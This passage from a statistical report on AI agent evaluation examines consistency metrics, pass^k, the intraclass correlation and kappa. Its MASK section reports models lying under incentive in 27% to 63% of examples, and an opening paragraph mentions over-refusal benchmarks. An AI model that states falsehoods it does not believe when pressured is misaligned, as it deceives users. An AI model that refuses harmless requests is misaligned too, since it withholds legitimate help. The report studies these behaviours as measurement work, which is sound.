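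A negative relation between capability and safety would be consistent with other reports. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and notes early evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

### Benchmarks designed to avoid the correlation

Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that look dangerous, and a model loses points for refusing them. Researchers created these benchmarks because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, correlated far more with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Models that refuse more harmful requests usually also refuse more harmless ones, so evaluators need to report both refusal and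 over-refusal scores.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Safetywashing*, aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. A model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney, and says so, is inaccurate but honest. MASK therefore compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model an incentive to state something false, for instance by asking it to write material for an organisation that would benefit. The model also gets three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the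 claims. If the model states the opposite of its belief when given the incentive, that counts as a lie. Comparing the belief with the truth gives a separate accuracy score. The automatic results matched human judgements in 86% of 150 examples checked by hand.

In the published ranking, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty (one minus the share of lies). MASK thus achieved its practical aim, because a developer can't raise the honesty score just by training a larger model. Honesty still correlated with scale, however, since larger models tended to score worse.

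Part of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. An answer counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief about the subject, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 60% of the examples and a large one on 90%, and both lie in 40% of those cases. The small model lies on 24% of all examples and the large one on 36%, so their honesty scores are 0.76 and 0.64, although they are equally willing to lie. Dividing the number of lies by the number of examples with a consistent belief would remove this effect.

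A model that evades every question would get a perfect honesty score, just as an agent that always fails can be perfectly consistent. Ren and colleagues therefore also report how often each model was openly honest, evasive or lying. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

Some evidence also suggests that the score responds to honesty itself. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the score by 12 percentage points in one small Llama 2 model and by 9 in another, even though the instruction could not have taught either model new facts.

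## Can consistency across repeated runs be separated from the success rate?

Accuracy and outcome consistency are calculated from the same record of passes and failures, so only the formula can separate them. Rabanser and colleagues designed theirs to do this, but the first version contained an error, and the corrected version still depends on accuracy.

### The original Princeton formula

Suppose an agent passes a task in three runs out of five. The outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the success rate p is 0.6. The squared distances of these outcomes from 0.6 add up to 1.2 (three times 0.16 plus two times 0.36). Dividing by the number of runs gives the variance of these five outcomes, 0.24. To estimate the variance of a larger population from a small sample, statisticians divide by one less than the number of runs, here four, which gives 0.3. The preprint used this sample variance.

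Rabanser and colleagues then divided the sample variance by p(1 − p), which they describe as the maximum variance for a given success rate, and subtracted the result from one. This is reasonable because an agent that succeeds half the time can vary more than one that succeeds 95% of the time, so the same variance should count for less in the first agent. They give this step as an example of how their metrics separate reliability from capability.

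With pass/fail results, however, the ratio is the same for every task on which the runs disagree. A task has Kp passes, each at a squared distance of (1 − p)² from the mean, and K(1 − p) failures, each at a squared distance of p². These sum to Kp(1 − p)² + K(1 − p)p² = Kp(1 − p). Dividing by K − 1 and then by p(1 − p) leaves K/(K − 1), which does not depend on the success rate. With five runs the ratio is 1.25, so the task scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, the software limited scores to the range from 0 to 1, so −0.25 became zero. If all five runs agreed, the variance was zero and the task scored 1.

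The original metric was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. An agent that passed a task four times out of five scored zero on it, the same as an agent that passed it twice. Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado independently reported the mistake, and Princeton University replaced the formula with (2p − 1)².

| Passes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
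|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The share of tasks on which all runs have the same outcome is a legitimate statistic, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would have the same outcome in all runs on 82% of tasks with two runs, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

### What the correction changed

Princeton University attributes the mistake to the choice of variance. Dividing by K − 1 overstates the spread of the observed results by a factor of K/(K − 1), and the corrected metric divides by K. But that change alone would not have changed any score. Dividing by K makes the variance exactly p(1 − p), so the ratio is exactly 1 and any task with mixed results still scores zero, though clipping is no longer needed.

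The scores changed because the denominator changed too. It is now 0.25, the highest variance a pass/fail task can have, which occurs at p = 0.5. The expression 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 equals 1 − 4p + 4p², or (2p − 1)².

The original approach couldn't have worked with either variance, because the success rate of a pass/fail task fully determines how much its results vary. A task with p = 0.6, for example, always has a variance of 0.24. Graded results can vary by different amounts around the same average: a mean mark of 60 out of 100 could come from five marks of 60 or from three marks of 100 and two of 0. Dividing the variance by the maximum possible for that average would distinguish the two cases. On a single pass/fail task, measuring consistency adds no information beyond the success rate, so any additional information has to come from how success rates differ between tasks.

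The correction also removed the basis for the claim of independence. It replaced division by p(1 − p), which attempted to adjust for the success rate, with division by a constant, which makes no such adjustment. The result, (2p − 1)², equals twice the chance that two runs agree, minus one. That chance rose with accuracy in the test on artificial agents, so outcome consistency does too, from 0.5 at 50% accuracy to 0.82 at 90%.

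### How accuracy limits the score

The exact relation between outcome consistency and accuracy takes three steps:

1. Expand the score of one task: (2p − 1)² = 4p² − 4p + 1.
2. Average over all tasks. The average of p is P, and the average of p² is P² + V, by the definition of variance.
3. Substitute these averages: 4P² + 4V − 4P + 1 = (2P − 1)² + 4V.

Average outcome consistency is therefore **(2P − 1)² + 4V**. The first term depends only on accuracy, so the two agents with 60% accuracy differ only in V, the variance in success rate across tasks. The agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks scores 0.04 + 4 × 0.24 = 1, and the agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04.

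Since V can't be negative, the score has a minimum that depends on accuracy. The maximum is always 1, which an agent reaches if, on each task, it either succeeds in every run or fails in every run.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

The same score can therefore mean different things at different accuracies. At 50% accuracy, a score of 0.7 means that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails most tasks. At 90% accuracy, 0.7 is barely above the floor, and an agent whose failures were spread almost evenly across the benchmark would get it. Rescaling the score by the distance between the floor and 1 would correct for this, and the intraclass correlation does something similar.

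The minimum possible consistency score is lowest at 50% accuracy and rises as accuracy approaches either 0% or 100%. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents (16.7%) has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

Improving an agent can also lower its consistency score. Suppose a developer gets the agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks to solve the other four half the time. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and no task becomes less likely to succeed, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.6. Some deployers would prefer the old version because they knew which four tasks to send to a person. The new version is better for most others, so a metric that records only a loss of reliability would mislead them.

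This complicates the Princeton study's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. That may be true, but a small model can also score well on consistency because it fails many tasks every time.

The other finding is that consistency changed steadily across GAIA's three difficulty levels, improving for some models as tasks got harder and getting worse for others. Rabanser and colleagues had reasoned that medium tasks might be the least consistent, since agents would reliably solve the easy ones and reliably fail the hard ones. The U-shape could produce the observed pattern. A strong agent's floor falls if its accuracy drops from 90% on easy tasks to 60% on hard ones, while a weak agent's floor rises if its accuracy drops from 40% to 10%. Comparing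 each agent's accuracy at the three levels would show how much of the pattern the U-shape explains.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) contains a clear example of consistent failure. An agent using a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed in 19.3% of runs. It passed 12 tasks every time, 12 some of the time, and 63 never. By this report's calculation, its outcome consistency is between 0.87 and 0.91, and the 63 tasks it never passed contribute 0.72 points of that score. A customer who saw only the consistency score would not know that the agent was unreliable on half of the 24 tasks it had shown it could solve.

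### Few runs make agents look more consistent

An agent that passes or fails every task by coin toss should have an outcome consistency of zero, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2. All five runs agree with probability 1/16, which gives a score of 1. They split four to one with probability 5/16, for a score of 0.36, and three to two with probability 10/16, for a score of 0.04. The average is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2.

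In general, the expected score is the true score plus (1 − true score)/K. The coin-tossing agent gets 0.5 with two runs and 0.1 with ten. With a single run, every agent scores 1, because there is no other run to disagree with. Many evaluations still use a single run. In *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), for example, 13 of the 14 agents attempted the 107 planning and scheduling problems only once, so their results contain no information about consistency.

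The bias matters little within the Princeton study, because every agent had five runs per task. It moves every expected score a fifth of the way towards 1, which shrinks the differences between agents by the same proportion but leaves their order unchanged. Comparing scores between studies with different numbers of runs would be misleading.

Evaluators can remove the bias by multiplying the average score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1. A score of 0.80 from five runs becomes 0.75. This is equivalent to keeping the preprint's sample variance and dividing it by the new denominator, 0.25. The Princeton University group blamed the sample variance for the error, but it would have been the better choice with that denominator. The group dropped it so that the metric would describe the runs they observed rather than a hypothetical population. However, most people who compare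 agents want to know what will happen on the next run.

The corrected estimate is useful only when averaged across tasks. A task with three passes in five runs gets −0.2, and raising such negative values to zero would bring the bias back.

### pass^k and pass@k

Many agent benchmarks avoid these difficulties by using pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed (p^k), averaged over all tasks. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the average chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k = 1, both equal accuracy.

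Evaluators have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimators. If an agent passes a task in c of K runs:

- pass^k = (c choose k) / (K choose k)
- pass@k = 1 − (K − c choose k) / (K choose k)

Here "c choose k" is the number of different sets of k runs among the c that passed. Suppose again that the agent passes three of five runs, and let k be 2. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Nine contain at least one pass, so pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36 for pass^2. That method overestimates pass^2 on average, for the same reason that outcome consistency is too high with few runs.

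If an agent's average success rate is P, its pass^k must lie between P^k and P. It can't be lower than P^k because the average of several numbers' kth powers is never less than the kth power of their average. For example, two tasks with success rates of 1 and 0.2 have an average rate of 0.6. Their pass^2 is the average of the squared rates, 0.52, which is higher than 0.6 squared, 0.36. Pass^k equals P if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and P^k if every task has the same success rate.

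| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same six tasks in ten | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Like outcome consistency, pass^5 clearly separates the two agents with 60% accuracy. But it gives almost the same result for the perfectly consistent 60% agent and the 90% agent whose failures could occur anywhere. The choice between those two should matter little to someone who needs five successes in a row and doesn't know in advance which tasks will work. However, pass^5 alone does not show whether failures are predictable.

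For k = 2, the two kinds of metric contain the same information once an agent's accuracy P is known. pass^2 is the average of p², which equals P² + V, so outcome consistency equals 4 × pass^2 − 4P + 1. However, a task that always fails adds a full point to the outcome consistency total and nothing to pass^2. pass^k is harder to misread because it rises with the success rate instead of following a U-shape, and it is best understood as a stricter form of accuracy.

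Another measure is the gap between pass@k and pass^k, which is the expected share of tasks on which k runs give mixed results. A perfectly consistent agent has a gap of zero at any accuracy, but the largest possible gap shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so this measure also depends on accuracy.

### Ten runs of the same software tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much real agents vary between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. For each problem, the agent has to change the code so that it passes automated tests. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and ran each combination at two temperatures, zero and the model developers' recommended setting. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

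Each configuration's accuracy varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs of the benchmark, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. A developer who tests a new version once could easily mistake luck for a two-point improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real difference of two points takes about nine runs per agent, and a difference of one point takes 36 (at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detection). These numbers cover only variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. Estimating how agents compare on other software problems adds uncertainty from the choice of benchmark tasks.

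With the temperature set to zero, the standard deviation stayed the same or rose in every case, although ten runs are too few to show that this setting makes results less stable. In one scaffold, the accuracy of the model DeepSWE-preview also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Two runs usually began to differ within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview in the same scaffold, the first difference typically came at the fifth token with the recommended temperature and at the 56th with temperature zero. In one example, two temperature-zero runs of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and looked in a single file, while the other searched the whole directory. The first run inserted its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

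Overall accuracy hides most of this variation, because a task that newly fails often offsets another that newly passes. The table shows two configurations at the recommended temperature. The last column, pass@5 minus pass^5, is this report's own calculation.

| Model and scaffold | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Tasks with mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
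| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

DeepSWE-preview's accuracy in single runs ranged only from 31.6% to 37.0%, but on more than a third of the tasks, five runs would be expected to include both a pass and a failure.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude from the narrower gap that higher-performing models solve tasks more consistently. It would be hard to tell from pass^5 alone whether this difference is real or only an effect of higher accuracy, because the lower limit of pass^5 is 0.5% for DeepSWE-preview and 10.3% for Devstral-2. The share of mixed results allows a fairer comparison. The two agents' accuracies are almost equally far from 50%, one below and one above, so chance alone would produce nearly the same share of mixed results for both. The ten-point difference in that share therefore probably reflects how the agents behave.

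The two configurations also use different scaffolds, so this comparison doesn't establish that better models are more consistent in general. Devstral-2 had an accuracy of only 35.4% in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, and five attempts raised its success rate by 24.9 points, compared with 12.7 in nano-agent. DeepSWE-preview had nearly the same accuracy in R2E-Gym, 34.4%, but gained 18.5 points. So the same model can vary much more in one scaffold than in another, and agents with similar accuracy can gain different amounts from retries.

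The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but the results section defines it as the gain from one attempt to five. The results section must be correct, because DeepSWE-preview alone has a gap of 37.4 points between pass@5 and pass^5.

### Benchmarks that require repeated success

Newer benchmarks have begun to focus on repeated success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks in which the agent's actions change the state of a simulated company's systems. Each agent attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 66.5% and passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs, a pass^20 of 47.5%. It failed 106 tasks in every run and had mixed results on the other 160.

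GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by accuracy, at 58.3%, but second by pass^20, at 46.9%. It was about eight points behind Claude Opus 5 on single attempts but less than one point behind on 20 in a row. Kimi-K3 showed the opposite pattern, passing 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.6% every time. These results are good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine consistency. Given its accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's pass^20 could have been anywhere from nearly zero to 58.3%, and it was close to the upper end.

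An agent that succeeds on a task 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so pass^20 mostly counts tasks on which the agent almost never fails. This metric suits a company that will repeat the same procedure thousands of times. For someone who will check each result and retry if necessary, Kimi-K3's 93.9% may be more relevant.

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) applies the same idea to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark tests models without tools so that the results don't depend on a scaffold. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations of its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The main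 measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and across the variations.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues interpret this drop as a substantial lack of reliability that single-attempt scores don't show. But some of the drop is arithmetic, because one failure is enough to fail a whole family. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any prompt correctly, it will get four prompts all right only 89% of the time, even with just one attempt at each.

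Family pass^4 also combines two properties that the Princeton study measures separately. A model may fail a family because it answers one prompt correctly on some runs but not others, which is inconsistency. It may also answer three variations correctly every time and always fail the fourth, which is consistent but shows sensitivity to phrasing. Retrying could help in the first case but not in the second. Kelly and colleagues also define pass^4 for individual prompts, which isolates the first problem.

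The choice of questions also affects the results. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts. This removed questions that were too easy to reveal differences between models, but it also selected for questions that models answer unreliably. The benchmark can show which models are more dependable on such questions, but its failure rates will be higher than those for easy questions in general.

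ShellBench tests agents with tools on 100 everyday tasks, which combine short requests with realistic collections of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and other files (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). Its creators based the tasks on more than ten million user requests. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) covers 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs, or about three runs of each task per configuration by this report's calculation.

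Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports consistency problems, but its headline results are still success rates for single attempts. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%, and the three best models were within 1.1 points of each other. Average results for the five scaffolds ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. Consistency is especially useful for choosing between models when their results are this close. A model with a 62.5% success rate could pass anywhere from 24% to 62.5% of tasks three times in a row.

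## Does the intraclass correlation give a fairer measure of consistency?

Since the minimum of outcome consistency depends on accuracy, a fairer measure would rescale the score between that minimum and 1:

1. The score is (2P − 1)² + 4V and its minimum is (2P − 1)², so the score is 4V above the minimum.
2. The distance from the minimum to 1 is 1 − (2P − 1)² = 4P(1 − P).
3. Dividing 4V by this distance gives **V / (P(1 − P))**.

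For pass/fail data, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. If someone picks a task at random and runs it once, the outcome has a variance of P(1 − P), where P is the overall success rate. The variance between tasks is V, so the ICC is V / [P(1 − P)]. An agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks and always fails the other four has an ICC of 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has an ICC of 0.

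Rescaling pass^2 to run from 0 to 1 gives the same formula. Pass^2 equals P² + V and must lie between P² and P, so its rescaled value is V / (P − P²). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests using the gap between pass^k and P^k as a quick check for anything that repeated runs have in common, such as the difficulty of the task. For k = 2 that gap is V, and the ICC divides it by its largest possible value, P − P².

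The ICC also equals the probability that a run succeeds if another run of the same task succeeded, P + V/P, minus the probability that it succeeds if the other run failed, P − V/(1 − P). For the agent that always solves the same six tasks, these probabilities are 100% and 0%. For the other agent, both are 60%, so one run's result gives no information about another's.

Unlike agreement between runs, the ICC passes the test on artificial agents. It is 0.5 at every accuracy because half of their tasks had a fixed result, which makes V half of P(1 − P).

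The ICC does not stay constant if "unchanged reliability" means that the odds of success change by the same factor on every task. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on half of its tasks and an 80% chance on the others, which gives an ICC of 0.36. If its odds of success on every task are multiplied by nine, the success rates rise to 69% and 97%, and the ICC drops to 0.14. An ICC computed on the logarithm of the odds would stay constant. However, *Sibling Models, Categorical Outcomes, and the Intra-Class Correlation* (2020) favors the untransformed version for binary outcomes because it doesn't require an assumption about how the underlying probabilities are distributed.

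### Estimating the ICC from a few runs

Evaluators see only a handful of runs per task, so they have to estimate the ICC. Here an agent attempts five tasks five times each:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

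The usual estimator compares two averages, called mean squares:

1. **Between tasks:** The squared distances of the five success rates from the overall accuracy, 0.6, add up to 0.72. Multiplying by the number of runs (5) and dividing by one less than the number of tasks (4) gives 0.9.
2. **Within tasks:** The squared distances of the outcomes from their own task's success rate add up to 1.2 for task C, 1.2 for task D and zero for the others. Dividing the total, 2.4, by 20 (five tasks times one less than the number of runs) gives 0.12.
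3. **ICC:** (0.9 − 0.12) / (0.9 + 4 × 0.12) = 0.57, where the 4 is again one less than the number of runs.

Putting the observed success rates straight into V / (P(1 − P)) would give 0.144 / 0.24 = 0.6. This estimate is too high on average, because luck makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones. The subtraction in the third step removes the extra spread.

### Sixty-four runs of each question

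In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed the ICC as a standard measure for agents. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 GAIA questions. They also ran eight model configurations, including Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models, on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. A run that timed out counted as a failure. Another model, o4-mini, judged the answers, so any inconsistency in its judgements counts as inconsistency in the agent.

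The last column of the table is this report's own calculation from the published variances.

| Questions | Model, with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 84% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 89% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 88% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 87% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 91% |
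| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 81% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 87% |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 82% |

The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.4955 to 0.7118 for FRAMES, but the results include a higher value, 0.735, for GPT-4o with search.

These results provide no evidence that the ICC simply follows accuracy. Mustahsan and colleagues also tested seven models on a sample of 50 GAIA questions. By this report's calculation, the correlation between ICC and accuracy was 0.44 across those seven models and −0.28 across the eight FRAMES configurations. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

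Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates of the intraclass correlation (ICC) stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on the easier questions but took at least 32 runs on GAIA Level 3. Estimates from only a few runs were consistently too high. For GPT-5 on Level 3, the ICC fell from 0.686 with two runs to 0.629 with 64.

The formula they used can explain this decline. It treats the variance of the observed success rates as the variance between tasks, without subtracting the noise from a limited number of runs. By this report's calculation, that noise alone would raise a 64-run estimate of 0.629 to 0.686 with two runs, which is the reported value. The same calculation predicts the two-run result to within about 0.01 for four of the other five combinations of model and level. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where it predicts 0.48 and the reported value is 0.43. The recommended numbers of runs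 therefore mostly reflect how many runs it takes for the bias to become small. The usual estimator largely avoids this bias even with few runs, although its results are noisier then.

### Should an accuracy gain count only if the ICC rises?

Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers choosing between agents to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also improves. In their own FRAMES results, GPT-5 scored 13.8 points higher than GPT-4o but had a much lower ICC, so developers following this advice would not trust the gain.

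Run-to-run variation is too small to explain the gain on those 50 questions. By this report's calculation, it gives the difference a standard error of about 0.7 points. GPT-5 was also the better choice for someone who needs repeated success, with a pass^2 of 68% compared with 57% for GPT-4o.

A high ICC can even make accuracy harder to estimate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the uncertainty of an accuracy score when the benchmark is a sample from a larger population of tasks. More runs reduce the part that comes from differences between runs, but only more tasks reduce the part that comes from differences between tasks. If most of the variance lies between tasks, repeating each task mostly produces the same results again. The 95% interval for accuracy on FRAMES was ±8.5 points for GPT-5 and ±11.8 for GPT-4o,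 even though GPT-5 had the lower ICC. (Part of the difference comes from GPT-5's higher accuracy.)

The rule can also reject improvements that leave no task worse off. When the agent that always solves the same six tasks learns to solve the other four half the time, its ICC falls from 1 to 0.375, much as its outcome consistency did. Conversely, when the agent with a 60% chance on every task loses all ability to solve half of them, its ICC rises from 0 to 0.43.

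Accuracy and the ICC sometimes improve together. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on the business tasks in Thinkingbox. Accuracy on the banking tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, and the ICC, which this report calculated from the published standard errors, rose from about 0.34 to 0.49. But the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, which the rise in ICC doesn't show. To decide whether a gain in accuracy is real, a developer needs a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy on the same tasks.

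### Why an agent with 99% accuracy can score zero

An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has an ICC of zero because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks, even though two of its runs agree 98% of the time. Under the guidelines that Mustahsan and colleagues adopt, this agent has "poor reliability" because its ICC is below 0.5.

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about this problem, which arises when they measure how often two doctors give the same patients the same diagnosis. If nearly all the patients are healthy, two doctors who hardly look at them can still agree most of the time. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the standard argument for correcting for this, which is that agreement no better than chance "tells us nothing at all".

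Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes a version for interchangeable raters, in which chance agreement is P² + (1 − P)². If the raters are two runs of an agent and the subjects are tasks, this version reduces to V / (P(1 − P)). Kraemer defined kappa in much the same way in 1979, as the variance across subjects of the probability of a positive rating, divided by P(1 − P). Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that four coefficients of this type are both chance-corrected measures of agreement and intraclass correlations.

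In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti objected that kappa can be low when agreement is high. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate the problem with examples of 100 cases each. In the terms of agent evaluation, three of them look like this:

| Both runs pass | One passes, one fails | Both runs fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
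| 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

The agent in the last row has 95% accuracy and the highest agreement, but the lowest kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the underlying criticism, which is that kappa can't reflect two raters' expertise when they call most cases positive because most really are. Kappa likewise doesn't reflect the consistency of an agent whose runs agree because it is good at every task.

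As a remedy, Byrt and colleagues proposed using twice the agreement rate minus one. This is the Princeton study's corrected formula for outcome consistency, and it makes the measure depend on accuracy again. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed another coefficient, AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one result is much more common. But AC1 also rises with accuracy. For an agent with the same chance of success on every task, it is 0.08 at 60% accuracy and 0.98 at 99%.

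The choice of coefficient affects how reliable the same ratings appear. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one rater agreed with a senior colleague on 91.2% of decisions. Kappa was 0.63, conventionally labelled "substantial" agreement, while AC1 was 0.885, or "almost perfect".

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own solution was to report agreement on positive and negative cases separately. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* also recommends this, because clinicians want to know whether they would get the same result if they repeated an assessment. For agents, the two numbers are the chance that a success repeats and the chance that a failure repeats. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task gets 99% and 1%, while an agent that always fails the same one task in a hundred and always passes the rest gets 100% and 100%. Adding the two numbers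 and subtracting 1 gives the ICC, so reporting them separately loses no information and avoids the first agent's misleading ICC of zero.

### The same agent on different benchmarks

The ICC depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose a benchmark has an easy half, where an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and a hard half, where it has a 10% chance. The ICC is zero within each half and 0.64 for the whole benchmark, although the agent behaves the same way in both analyses. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) corrected for a similar effect when it used the ICC to compare agent configurations. Pooling raw scores from several tasks would have produced a higher ICC than on any single task, so the study first subtracted each task's average.

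A model's ICC can also differ widely between real sets of benchmark tasks. Before the extra training, Qwen3.8-27B had an ICC of about 0.34 on Thinkingbox's banking tasks and about 0.70 on its retail tasks, by this report's calculation from Milletarì and Kundu's standard errors. This may only be because the retail tasks vary more in difficulty for this model. So if one agent has an ICC of 0.7 on its developer's benchmark and another has 0.5 on a different one, those figures don't show which agent is more consistent.

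Psychologists call a version of this problem the reliability paradox (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017). An experiment that produces nearly the same effect in everyone is usually bad at measuring differences between people, because they vary so little. *Are we capturing individual differences?* concludes that reliability is a property of the sample, not of the measure itself, and that each study should ideally report its own reliability.

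Comparing agents on the same tasks solves only part of the problem, because tasks that vary widely in difficulty for one agent may all be easy for another.

### One failure can change the result

The ICC is also hard to estimate when nearly every run succeeds or nearly every run fails. If an agent fails only two of 130 runs on the Princeton study's 26 τ-bench tasks, the estimated ICC is 0.25 when both failures are on the same task and −0.01 when they are on different tasks. If all 130 runs succeed, both mean squares are zero and the ICC is undefined.

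A correct calculation can give a negative ICC. *A strictly positive estimator of intra-cluster correlation* (Gabler, Ganninger and Lahiri, 2011) notes that the usual method often produces negative estimates, even though a share of variance can't be negative. As with outcome consistency, evaluators should not raise these estimates to zero. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens) calls kappa "precarious" when one result is much more common than the other. Evaluators therefore need to report a confidence interval with the ICC, along with the number of successes and failures used to calculate it.

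### Recurring failures and repeatable results

The ICC works best as a measure of whether failures are concentrated on particular tasks. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated it for four combinations of model and scaffold, using 147,002 runs of coding agents on software problems. The ICC ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so most of the variation in outcomes was between problems.

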